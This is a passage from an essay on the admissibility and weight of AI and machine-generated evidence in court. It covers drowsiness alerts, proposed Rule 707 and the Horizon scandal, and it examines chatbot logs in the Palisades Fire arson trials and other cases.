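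The right does apply to people who vouch for the machine. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not present another analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for an opinion. If one of the carmaker's engineers writes a report for the prosecution saying the alert was reliable, the prosecutor can't have a colleague present it instead. Lower courts disagree about whether the colleague could rely on the report without disclosing it, though Furman notes that most appear to have said no.

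All this is simpler if the prosecutor offers the alert only to show that the driver was warned, because even a mistaken alert can show that.

### Why a machine makes no hearsay statement

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the evidence included a Google Earth marker on the American side of the border. To find out whether a person or the program had placed it, the appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth and got an identical marker. They concluded that the program had placed it, so no person had made a statement. They added that if a defendant challenged the program's reliability, prosecutors would have to prove it, for instance by calling a programmer or someone who worked with the program regularly. Prosecutors did not have to do so in this case because the defendant had not raised that challenge.

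In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a driver was tried for driving under the influence of alcohol and the drug PCP. Three technicians had run his blood through a laboratory machine, but only their director testified. The appeals court held that the raw results came from the machine, not the technicians, so the driver had no absent human speaker to confront. A dissenting judge would have treated the results as the technicians' statements.

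These rulings make sense as readings of a rule about people, since a machine can't take an oath or be meaningfully cross-examined. But the hearsay rule excludes an absent person's statement because nobody can cross-examine that person, whereas courts treat the same problem with a machine as a reason the rule doesn't apply. They then rely on authentication to catch the machine's mistakes, though that standard was designed mainly to establish what an item is and where it came from.

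The result in the border case was also easier to check than a drowsiness alert, because anyone can enter the coordinates again. The car has usually kept no images of the driver's face at 06:42, so a judge can't repeat the assessment.

### Why a user's own words pass more easily

Suppose the prosecutor has a chat log in which the driver typed, at six that morning, "I've been up all night and I still have to drive to Leeds." A person wrote this, so it is a statement. But under Rule 801(d)(2) the hearsay rule does not cover a party's own statement when an opponent offers it against that party. The driver has little ground to object that the writer can't be cross-examined, because the driver is the writer. The driver can take the stand to explain the message, but would then face the prosecutor's questions.

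The prosecutor also does not need an expert to interpret an ordinary English sentence. The main dispute will be about authentication. The operator can certify that the message came from a certain account, but the prosecutor needs further evidence to show who typed it, such as a fingerprint used to unlock the phone or details only the driver would have known.

The rule covers only statements offered against the person who made them. If the driver had typed "I slept well and feel fine", the prosecutor would have no reason to offer it, and the driver's lawyer might run into the hearsay rule. The exception for statements about a person's present state of mind or body would probably help here. If a prosecutor uses only part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the defence introduce the rest when fairness requires it, even over a hearsay objection. A user who asked about poisons and mentioned a novel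 in the next line should therefore be able to get both lines before the jury.

A file that an operator sends to the police may contain several kinds of evidence. The user's messages are the user's own statements. A classifier's label for those messages, such as "planning violence", is machine output and raises the same reliability problem as the drowsiness alert. A note by the company's reviewer that the threat "seems credible" is a human statement, and if the reviewer wrote it for the police, the prosecutor will probably have to call the reviewer as a witness. A judge could admit the messages and exclude both the label and the note. Jurors would lose little, because they could read the messages themselves, whereas in the drowsiness case they have only the alert.

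### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the committee published a draft Rule 707 to keep machine output from avoiding Rule 702, the test for expert testimony. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same conclusion would have to. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

After public comment, the committee rewrote the proposed rule. The version in Furman's report applies to "a product of artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the system applied them reliably to the case. These requirements closely follow Rule 702. Meeting them "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional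 circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must also get reasonable notice.

A note attached to the draft lists matters for the judge to consider, and the prosecutor with the drowsiness alert would struggle with nearly all of them:

| What the judge would consider | Difficulty with the drowsiness alert |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the people concerned | The data may include nobody whose eyelids always droop |
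| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions | A carmaker may have tested it on very few people, none of them rested |
| Whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | The car kept the alert but not the images behind it |
| Whether independent evaluators and the opponent have had access | The carmaker may refuse to license the system for research |
| Whether the opponent knows how and why the system works | The carmaker may treat the details as trade secrets |

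The note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But a party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. That seems right, since an unexplained system with a measured error rate can be better evidence than a well-explained one that nobody has tested, if the studies counted false alarms as well as misses.

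A prosecutor might also argue that the rule doesn't cover the alert, because it applies only where a human would have needed to qualify as an expert, and ordinary witnesses may testify that someone looked tired. The defence could answer that the camera, unlike a passenger, calculated eyelid positions and compared them with patterns from training, and that a human who reached a conclusion that way would be giving technical evidence. The defence has the better argument, but the draft does not settle the point. Similar disputes would arise over software that judges whether a driver was distracted or a message was angry.

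### What the commenters wanted, and why the rule stalled

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) liked the aim but thought the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. That concern is understandable, since a rule that sets conditions for using AI without an expert might seem to encourage parties to try. According to the revised note, however, these conditions will ordinarily be impossible to meet without an expert.

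Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes the lawyers at a January 2026 hearing as sceptical. One witness said in written testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) that they had found no case in which a party had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

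Both observations could be accurate. Generative AI is only part of what the rule covers, and a search of published decisions finds only disputes that a judge wrote about. If a defendant pleads guilty after seeing an alert, or a defence lawyer doesn't know there is anything to object to, no decision will mention it.

The Justice Department's representative had voted against publishing the first draft. Prosecutors would do much of the extra work in criminal cases, since they usually offer the machine's output as evidence. If a judge admits an alert based on a validation study, public defenders may have to pay an expert to find the study's flaws, with no prosecution expert to question about them in court.

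On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised rule forward. It agreed that the changes would require a new round of public comment, but wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the draft first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October, and Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked it to consider what happens after a judge admits AI evidence. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* says the evidence might pass the judge's test and then reach the jury with no expert available for cross-examination. The revised draft allows this. Its note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That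 warning is a weak substitute for cross-examining an engineer, who might admit, for example, that nobody tested the camera on drivers with glasses.

The further study has not produced a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers, the speed of the technology and how to define AI. The definition is difficult because the draft covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That clearly includes a drowsiness monitor, but it might also include a lane-departure warning that uses no machine learning.

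In the meantime, a judge who thinks an alert amounts to an expert opinion can require an expert under the existing Rule 702. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a different proposal, from the law professor Edward Imwinkelried, to abolish the authentication rule for processes and systems. This would stop parties from presenting a modest showing under that rule as proof that the machine was accurate. The 2026 draft would have kept the rule but made clear that satisfying it is not enough for AI output that resembles an expert opinion.

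Ontario has continued with its own rules for civil cases. The draft covers both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and the text is expected in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### When someone says that a record is fake

A chat log can also be forged. Anyone can edit a screenshot in minutes, and AI tools can produce a convincing dashcam clip. The American committee has drafted another rule, 901(c), for AI forgeries. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine, which is a higher standard than usual.

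The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few disputes of this kind. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 had dealt with one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The figure excludes any fakes that nobody noticed.

Requiring whoever alleges a forgery to produce evidence first prevents defendants from delaying every trial by calling the video fake. The rule is harder on a real victim of forgery who has only their own denial. The operator's copy is usually the best way to check whether a chat is real. If a former partner produces a screenshot of a threatening conversation and the operator has no record of it on the account, that is good evidence of fabrication, provided the operator would still have a record of a real conversation.

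### Courts that appoint their own expert

German and Swiss criminal courts have no special reliability test that the alert must pass before the judges may consider it. *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* by Gless, Lederer and Weigend compares American and German law. An American judge mainly decides what a jury may hear from experts whom the parties have chosen. A German court has its own duty to find out the truth. It chooses and instructs an expert when it lacks the necessary knowledge, weighs the evidence freely and gives written reasons that a higher court can check.

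This helps a driver who can't afford to hire an engineer, because the court's expert doesn't work for the prosecution and judges who convict have to explain in writing why they believed the alert. If the expert reports that nobody can tell whether the system was right, the judges must address that finding.

It also makes the defence depend heavily on one expert. The accused can question the expert and ask for another, but a German court can often refuse if it considers the matter settled and has no reason to doubt the first expert's competence. Swiss courts treat a report commissioned by the defence as part of that side's argument and give it less weight than the official expert's. An official expert who gets information only from the carmaker may repeat the carmaker's view of its own product. The system also protects only those whose cases reach this stage. Müller accepted a penalty order,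 so no judge had to decide whether to appoint an expert.

In German speeding cases, judges may accept the result of an officially approved measuring device, used as intended, without an expert report unless there are concrete signs of error. Drivers need the data to look for such signs, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that they are in principle entitled to see relevant measurement data that exist outside the case file. But some devices don't save the raw data. Saarland's constitutional court ruled in 2019 that results from such a device were unusable, but in 2023 the federal court declined to take up a driver's complaint on the subject.

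Drowsiness monitors deserve less trust because nobody designed them to produce evidence. Someone who wants to check an alert also has no raw data to check it against.

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, both countries may admit electronic evidence under their own rules, but they can't make it practically impossible to contest. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was electronic data indicating that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. He had asked for the raw data and an independent examination. The European court found his trial unfair because he had no real opportunity to challenge the evidence and the Turkish judges had not adequately explained why they refused his requests.

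### England and the Post Office's computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Previously, a 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this unworkable, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999 so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove that every till and telephone exchange worked.

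In the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of Britain's Post Office branches, and they had to cover any missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office frequently treated it as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once.

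Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. At trial, her defence argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might be at fault, and it had repeatedly asked for more information about the system. But she couldn't see how Horizon had arrived at its figures, and an accounting error on a remote server would have left no trace in her branch.

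In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs that could produce false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors all along. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The Post Office also contributed to the convictions by withholding information that the law already required it to disclose, and a more honest prosecutor would have prevented many of them. But the presumption made the concealment more effective, because a defendant needed some evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and the prosecution's side had that evidence.

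In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely captures or records. A drowsiness alert would probably belong to the first group and a chat log to the second. The distinction is harder to apply when the same file contains both.

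AI makes the presumption that a computer was working properly harder to defend, because a system can work perfectly and still be wrong about the person. Horizon was malfunctioning when it reported a false shortfall, but a drowsiness monitor that flags a rested driver with drooping eyelids may be working as designed. Proof that the monitor was working properly is then only weak evidence that the driver was drowsy. A useful rule would require the prosecutor to disclose known errors and the measured rate of false alarms before relying on the alert, without requiring a full technical trial over every timestamp.

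### Asking what the alert rests on

The easiest way to challenge a car's drowsiness alert is to ask good questions about it. In *Robot Testimony?*, Silverman, Arnold and Gless want courts to approach such evidence in a standard way rather than improvise in each case. Their questions start with matters unrelated to AI, such as who was driving and whether anyone could have altered the data. They then cover what the sensors measured, how the software turned those measurements into an alert and whether anyone has validated the threshold for issuing one. A court also needs to know what else could have caused the same signs, and how likely the alert would have been if the driver had been fully awake.

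These questions can reveal that little evidence supports an entry that seems certain, for instance because nobody has measured how often the system alerts rested drivers. The answers can also strengthen the prosecution's case. If the log shows six alerts in an hour, each caused by a different sign of sleepiness, the defense will find it much harder to argue that the system misread the driver's eyelids.

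Usually only the manufacturer's staff can answer questions about the system, and a defendant may be unable to make them come to court, particularly if the company is abroad. The prosecution's expert may know no more than the defence. Judges should then count the missing answer against the party relying on the alert. If they merely note that the defence failed to prove a fault, they repeat the mistake of the Horizon cases.

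### Comparing other cars of the same model

A single driver can't tell whether an odd alert was a freak event or a common fault, but data from thousands of drivers might show which it was. Gless, Di and Silverman therefore propose in *Ca(r)veat Emptor* that people accused based on a car's data should be able to use crowdsourced data from other cars. If many owners report drowsiness alerts while driving into low sun, and the accused was driving east at dawn, the defence can argue that the sun triggered the alert, an explanation that inspecting one car would not have produced.

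Safety regulators already use owners' reports in this way. In February 2022 the American road safety agency opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints that the cars had braked unexpectedly. The complaints couldn't establish how often the fault occurred, because annoyed owners are more likely to write in than satisfied ones, but they were enough to justify an investigation.

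To get better figures, volunteers would have to note every alert and how tired they felt. Suppose 500 drivers do this for a month and record 1,000 alerts, 400 of them while they felt wide awake. That would suggest a serious problem with false alarms, though sleepy people are often poor judges of their own sleepiness. To calculate the likelihood ratio, the drivers would also have to record how they felt during the hours when no alert sounded.

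There are several obstacles. Most owners have no copy of their car's alerts, and European rules require the drowsiness system to delete its data. Two cars of the same model may have different cameras or software. The manufacturer may have far better data from its own testing but no wish to help a defendant who blames its product. Even a good survey describes the model in general, so the defence still has to connect the fault to what happened at 06:42. For fleet dashcams, an employer's logs of dismissed alerts would be a more practical source.

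### Getting the code and the raw data

Reading a program's source code can uncover errors that are not apparent from its results. In *State v. Chun* (2008), experts for both sides examined the code of a breath-testing device and found an error that could give a wrong result when the device took a third breath sample. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted the device in general, but required changes and limited the use of some results.

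Manufacturers often object to disclosing their code on the ground that it is a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about this objection in cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to make the company give its source code to a murder defendant because it found he had not shown that he needed it. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order that restricted who could see the code and what they could do with it. The New Jersey approach is better in most criminal cases because it still protects the code from competitors, which is the purpose of a trade secret, and a defence expert doesn't need to publish the code.

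The code of a system that learned from examples may reveal much less, though. An engineer can read how the program loads an image and compares a score with a threshold, but the judgement depends on millions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as reasons. The defence would usually gain more from a working copy, which it could test on videos of rested people with drooping eyelids, or on the defendant after a good night's sleep, and count the false alarms.

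An expert can use raw data to answer the narrower question of what happened on this occasion. If the car had kept a minute of video from before the alert, the expert could see whether the driver's head fell forward or the driver was squinting into the sun. But a court order can't recover images that the car deleted a second after processing them. Even when the manufacturer has kept data, the data may be in a format that only its own software can open.

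Software updates also make a record harder to test. By the time of the trial, the manufacturer may have replaced the software over the air several times, or an operator may have retired the classifier that flagged a chat. A defence expert who finds many false alarms in the current version has not proved that the old one made them. Likewise, a manufacturer can't show that the old version was reliable with a validation study that covers only the new one. A prosecutor or defence lawyer who expects a dispute should therefore ask the company in the first weeks, before anyone appoints an expert, to keep the old version in working order. For a language model, the operator must also keep its instructions and settings. Repeated tests may still give different answers, but that variation is useful evidence of how firm the original judgement was.

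### Testing a machine like a witness

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth argues that courts already have many ways of testing a human source and should adapt them to machines. Lawyers can attack an absent speaker's credibility by showing that the person was biased or has said something different. For a machine, they could examine its design, past errors and other outputs. Roth would give the opposing party access before trial to test the machine with different inputs and assumptions. Where a programmer's choices matter, the programmer might have to testify. Jurors might need instructions about a machine's particular weaknesses, and for some kinds of machine evidence the law might require corroboration, as it sometimes does for confessions.

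Comparing the outputs of different systems can be an effective way to challenge a machine record. In a New York murder case that ended in an acquittal in 2016, one DNA program linked the defendant to the crime and another found no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the result that incriminated him. A lawyer could also run dashcam footage through a competitor's drowsiness monitor, or give a chat to three different classifiers. If the results differed, that would show that the answer depends on the choice of product. The companies may have trained their systems on similar data, though, which would make agreement less informative than it looks.

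Roth's approach did not influence any binding rule on AI, but parts of the 2026 draft resemble it. The note to Rule 707 mentions impeaching AI output with prior inconsistent results, and Furman lists independent evaluation among the things a judge should look for. Companies can block such evaluation through their licence terms, by refusing to sell to researchers or forbidding them to publish error rates. A court can't easily rewrite those terms, but it can refuse to admit the output of a product whose maker won't let outsiders test it.

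Corroboration needs the least cooperation from the manufacturer. In the dawn collision, the prosecutor could look for skid marks, evidence of the driver's working hours, and a motorist who saw the car weaving. The message typed at six that morning would also count, since it comes from the driver, independently of the camera. A second alert from the same camera would add much less, since it could repeat the first one's mistake.

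## Weighing chatbot logs as proof of intention

A driver who tells a chatbot that they have been up all night has admitted the fact a prosecutor needs. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had less direct evidence from chatbot logs when they tried Jonathan Rinderknecht for arson in 2026. They had more than 8,000 of his exchanges with ChatGPT and used some to argue that he was angry enough at the rich to start a fire above a wealthy neighbourhood. The first jury came close to acquitting him, and a second convicted him.

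### The fire above Pacific Palisades

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2025, brush caught fire near a hiking trail above Pacific Palisades, an affluent district of Los Angeles. Firefighters believed they had put it out, but prosecutors say it kept smouldering among the roots. On 7 January strong winds revived it as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings.

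Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had dropped off a passenger nearby and walked up the trail. His lawyers accepted that he was there and saw the flames, and he called 911 more than a dozen times. The main dispute was whether he had lit the fire. *Jurors deadlocked in arson trial of Palisades Fire suspect* (ABC7, 2026) reports that location data from his phone carrier put him 30 feet from the fire as it grew, though he had told investigators that he first saw it from near the bottom of the trail. Prosecutors said he had used a barbecue lighter that investigators found in his rented car. The defence pointed out that prosecutors had no accelerant, eyewitness or confession (Hayes, 2026, *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*).

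The defence blamed New Year fireworks. Two residents and a security guard testified that they saw flashes or heard bangs, and two of the witnesses had seen teenagers running down the trail afterwards. But government witnesses had reviewed thousands of hours of security footage and seen no fireworks near the spot, according to Hannah, Watt and Andone in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*.

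### What the first jury saw of his chats

Prosecutors said that Rinderknecht wanted revenge on society. Michael Montevidoni, the agent who led the investigation for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), had gone through the 8,000 exchanges. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht used ChatGPT as a "diary" and kept returning to inequality, climate change and his own inability to do anything about them. Rinderknecht had asked it, "Why am I so angry all the time?" and had told it that the cost of living and his loneliness made him anxious.

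Other prompts asked for pictures. In the opening statement, a prosecutor showed jurors a prompt from six months earlier that said, "So on the far left, we're going to have a burning forest" (Newsday, 2026), and asked for people running away from it. Another prompt asked for a tsunami and burning trees, with people screaming and drowning. ChatGPT replied that its content policy did not allow it to depict widespread suffering. Rinderknecht answered, "That's the reality," according to News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026). He also swore at the chatbot for refusing.

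Clough (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* that Judge Anne Hwang refused in April 2026 to suppress the evidence investigators found under their warrants, including the images on the defendant's phone. That ruling concerned how investigators had obtained the images, not whether a jury should see them. In May she let prosecutors show jurors the prompts but kept the images out of the trial. The defence lawyer, Steve Haney, told the Associated Press (2026) that the images were "very, very prejudicial" and taken out of context.

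There is a good case for separating the prompts from the pictures. Rinderknecht wrote the prompts himself, but an image model determined much of what the pictures show, such as how high the flames rose and how frightened the people looked. Jurors from Los Angeles, who had seen parts of their own city burn, would also have found such a picture hard to put out of their minds.

Hwang told the jurors that the chats were evidence only of Rinderknecht's possible motive, state of mind or intent, not of the arson itself. American courts limit evidence this way because prosecutors may not use a defendant's bad character to argue that he probably committed the crime. The instruction was hard to follow because Rinderknecht denied lighting the fire, and his state of mind mattered only if he had lit it. Jurors could reason that a motive made him somewhat more likely to have done it, but they were not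 supposed to conclude from his swearing at a chatbot about drowning crowds that he was the sort of person who starts fires.

Haney used the logs too. On cross-examination, Montevidoni agreed that he had found no searches about arson or about which lighter or torch to use, and no purchases of fire-starting materials. Prosecutors wanted to respond with two pieces of evidence that Hwang had excluded before the trial: prompts indicating that Rinderknecht had burned a Bible, and his threat to burn down his sister's house, which Haney said came five months after the hillside fire. The Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible* reports that Hwang still kept both out, but barred Haney from arguing that his client had no history of burning things or threatening to.

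The lack of searches about arson helps the defence less than it seems to. Nobody needs instructions to set dry brush alight with a barbecue lighter, so a guilty person would probably have left no such searches either. The argument would be stronger in a poisoning case, because most poisoners would have to look up a dose.

### One question, typed during the fire

Rinderknecht entered the prompt closest to the crime while he was trying to reach 911. He recorded his phone's screen as he asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of ..." Prosecutors said he was creating an alibi, using the recording to look like a helpful citizen and the question to suggest an accident.

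The defence said the defendant behaved as a concerned citizen would. Ed Nordskog, a retired arson detective, testified that he knew of no arsonist who had repeatedly called 911 and then stayed at the scene. An ATF agent testified that arsonists do call 911 and return to the scene.

A third reading, which suited neither side, is that Rinderknecht feared his own cigarette had started the fire. He told investigators that he might have smoked one or two on the trail, though he could not remember the brand or how he had lit them. Investigators later ruled out cigarettes as the cause, but he could not have known that on the night of the fire. The screen recording fits this reading less well, although someone who expects to be blamed might also want a record. Because an arsonist, a careless smoker and a nervous bystander could all have typed the question, jurors had to choose among them using other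 evidence, such as where he had been standing and what he later told investigators.

### Ten to two for acquittal, then guilty

On 26 June 2026 the first jury deadlocked ten to two for acquittal, and Hwang declared a mistrial. One of the ten, who gave only her first name, Syrena, said there was "just not enough proof". In Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026), she says that Rinderknecht was "just being human" when he used ChatGPT and that she often talks to it too. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that a juror, apparently the same woman, told CBS LA that the logs proved nothing.

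Her experience as a user probably helped her judge the angry messages, since she knew how ordinary such messages can be, but it was less helpful for judging a question about blame typed beside a growing fire. She also wasn't convinced that Rinderknecht had been alone in the area, and she thought firefighters shared responsibility for the later disaster. In the Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026), Laurie Levenson, a law professor at Loyola Law School, said prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive. She advised them to bring a new jury "really solid evidence, not just inferences".

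For the retrial, prosecutors dropped one of the three charges and limited another to the first fire. According to the Associated Press's *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026), they said less about his resentment of the rich and concentrated on his movements, images from fire-detection cameras, experts who ruled out other causes, and his mood in the hours before the fire. To show his mood, they relied on Uber passengers and texts to his then-girlfriend. They still used the question about cigarettes.

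On 20 November 2026, the second jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the trial lasted 14 days. Each count carries between five and 20 years in prison, and the court plans to sentence him in March 2027. Haney said the defence would consider an appeal.

A juror who gave his name as Cameron said that when deliberations began, he was the only one who thought Rinderknecht not guilty, with one other juror undecided. He told the Associated Press that the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's "own testimony" that he was on the hill, smelled no fire and saw no fireworks. Cameron may have meant Rinderknecht's interviews with investigators, in which he said he saw "zero fireworks". Those statements contradicted the defence's explanation for the fire, which a chatbot prompt about a burning forest could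 not do.

It is unclear whether prosecutors won because they relied less on his opinions. The charges, the presentation and the jurors all changed between the trials, and one juror's account doesn't show how the other eleven weighed the chats.

### Cases where the prompt is closer to the act

In August 2025 someone damaged 17 cars in a university car park in Springfield, Missouri. Police say that a 19-year-old student wrote to ChatGPT soon afterwards about smashing cars, and asked how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could tell it was him. Police also cited security footage and location data. Prosecutors charged him with felony property damage. If the log is as police describe it, it ties him to a particular act within hours of that act. Nothing Rinderknecht typed ties him to lighting the fire in this way.

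A murder case in Seoul depends on what the accused knew. Two men died in early 2026 after a woman in her early twenties gave them drinks containing sedatives. Police say she admitted adding her prescription medicine to the drinks but said she had not expected anyone to die. They also say she had asked ChatGPT what happens when someone takes sleeping pills with alcohol, how many would be dangerous and whether the combination could kill. Prosecutors charged her with murder.

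Since she admitted the act, the dispute is over mens rea, and the chats bear directly on it. ChatGPT's answers matter as much as her questions. If ChatGPT told her that the mixture could kill, the chats show that she was warned, much as a stored alert can show that a driver was warned. A warning does not prove that she wanted anyone dead, but Korean law can treat a person who foresees a death and accepts it as having intended it. A question typed before the first death would be much stronger evidence of what she knew than one typed after the second.

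Florida prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh in April 2026 with murdering his flatmate and another doctoral student at the University of South Florida. They cite blood found in the flat and allege that, a few days before the two disappeared, he asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a person in a rubbish bag and threw it in a dumpster. These are allegations, and a horror writer could have asked the same question. But research for a story would be a much less believable explanation if prosecutors proved that the killer disposed of a body in a similar way days later.

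### Four kinds of prompt and their innocent explanations

The same prompt can be strong evidence on one issue and nearly worthless on another, so it helps to sort prompts by what they could show.

| Kind of prompt | Innocent explanations | What would help to rule them out |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | A joke, a boast or fiction; covering for a friend; another person using the account | Correct details that were not public; evidence of who held the device |
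| Question before the act | A novel, a job, a fear for someone's safety, the user's own illness | Purchases or actions that follow the chatbot's answer; a proper search for the draft or illness that finds nothing |
| Question after the act | Fear of wrongful blame; a witness's shock; interest in the news | A time before anyone else could have known; knowledge that a bystander would lack |
| Mood or fantasy | Ordinary anger, politics, art, loneliness | A move from general anger to a particular place, person and time, with preparations outside the chat |

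A confession is evidence of the act and sometimes of the intention. But people confess falsely even to police officers, who can charge them, and boasting to a chatbot is less risky. The Missouri log would be much weaker evidence if the student had written only that he had "smashed some cars" and the police had no footage.

A question asked before the act can prove knowledge and, with other evidence, a plan, but not that the plan was carried out. Someone who asks how many pills would be fatal may be considering suicide, a possibility that an investigator looking only for a murderer might overlook.

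Questions people ask a chatbot after the act are often about concealment. About a week after investigators interviewed Rinderknecht and seized his devices, he asked ChatGPT how to make sure all media and messages were gone from an iCloud account. A guilty man might ask that, but so might an innocent man who had filmed himself saying he was having a mental breakdown and had sent a woman vile messages. Jurors needed to know what he had deleted to tell the difference, but investigators never got access to the full account.

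An alarming prompt may be weak evidence about a crime committed months earlier. Montevidoni testified that in the summer of 2025 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the address of the head of the delivery company DoorDash, said he was going to kill him, and asked whether the man had children and security cameras. If the testimony is accurate, this was a serious threat against a named person, and a reviewer at OpenAI would have had good reason to consider reporting it. But it is weak evidence about who set a hillside on fire six months earlier. By that summer Rinderknecht may have been angrier, and he had spent months as a suspect.

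### Why a long log nearly always contains something

Investigators usually read the whole log and show the jury a few lines of it. Suppose an innocent person has typed 2,000 prompts, and each has a 0.1% chance of looking incriminating after a particular crime. The chance that at least one looks incriminating is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

Suppose that a guilty person is certain to have typed at least one prompt that sounds incriminating, while an innocent person has an 86% chance of having done so. The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 86%, or about 1.2. A juror who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before hearing about the log should now put the chance of guilt at about 54%. Finding the prompt hardly changes the odds, even if it sounds terrible when a prosecutor reads it aloud.

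The longer a chatbot log is, the more likely it is to contain a suspicious prompt even if the user is innocent. If 0.1% of an innocent person's prompts look suspicious, a log of 8,000 prompts, roughly the size of Rinderknecht's, has a 99.97% chance of containing at least one. A jury would then learn almost nothing from finding one. The 0.1% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure, which would vary a great deal from person to person. A crime writer or a lonely man with strong political views would have far more suspicious prompts than someone who only asks for recipes, and those prompts would come in clusters.

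Which parts of a log look incriminating also depends on the crime. One of Rinderknecht's prompts asked for burning trees and a tsunami. Investigators looking into a fire noticed the burning trees. If they had suspected him of opening a dam, they could have quoted the tsunami instead.

A theory about motive can also influence which entries investigators select. Nordskog said that investigators were "choosing to look at information in a very sinister way". Before the first trial, the defence asked to tell jurors about an earlier case led by one of the ATF agents, Matthew Beals. According to the Washington Examiner's *Palisades fire suspect appears at evidentiary hearing ahead of trial* (2026), officials in that case suspected a young sailor, Ryan Mays, of burning a navy ship because he resented authority. A military court acquitted him. One acquittal doesn't prove that an agent is biased. But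 it is easy to assemble the story of an angry young man from a diary of 8,000 entries, and investigators who already believe that story will notice the entries that fit it.

The best remedy is for investigators to decide what to look for before they read the log. Suppose they commit to checking only the 20 prompts typed in the day before the crime. At the same 0.1% rate, an innocent person has a 2% chance of having typed a suspicious one. If 40% of guilty people would have typed one, the likelihood ratio is about 20. This search would miss most guilty people, but a suspicious prompt found this way is much stronger evidence than one found by searching the whole log.

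If investigators have already read everything, the defence can still repair some of the damage. It can show the jury how many prompts the investigators searched and how often similar ones appeared in months without a fire. It could also ask several people who know nothing about the case to read the prosecution's selection mixed with a random sample of prompts and mark any that seem suspicious. If they mark the random prompts as often as the selected ones, the selection reflects little more than the investigators' theory.

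### A detail that was never published

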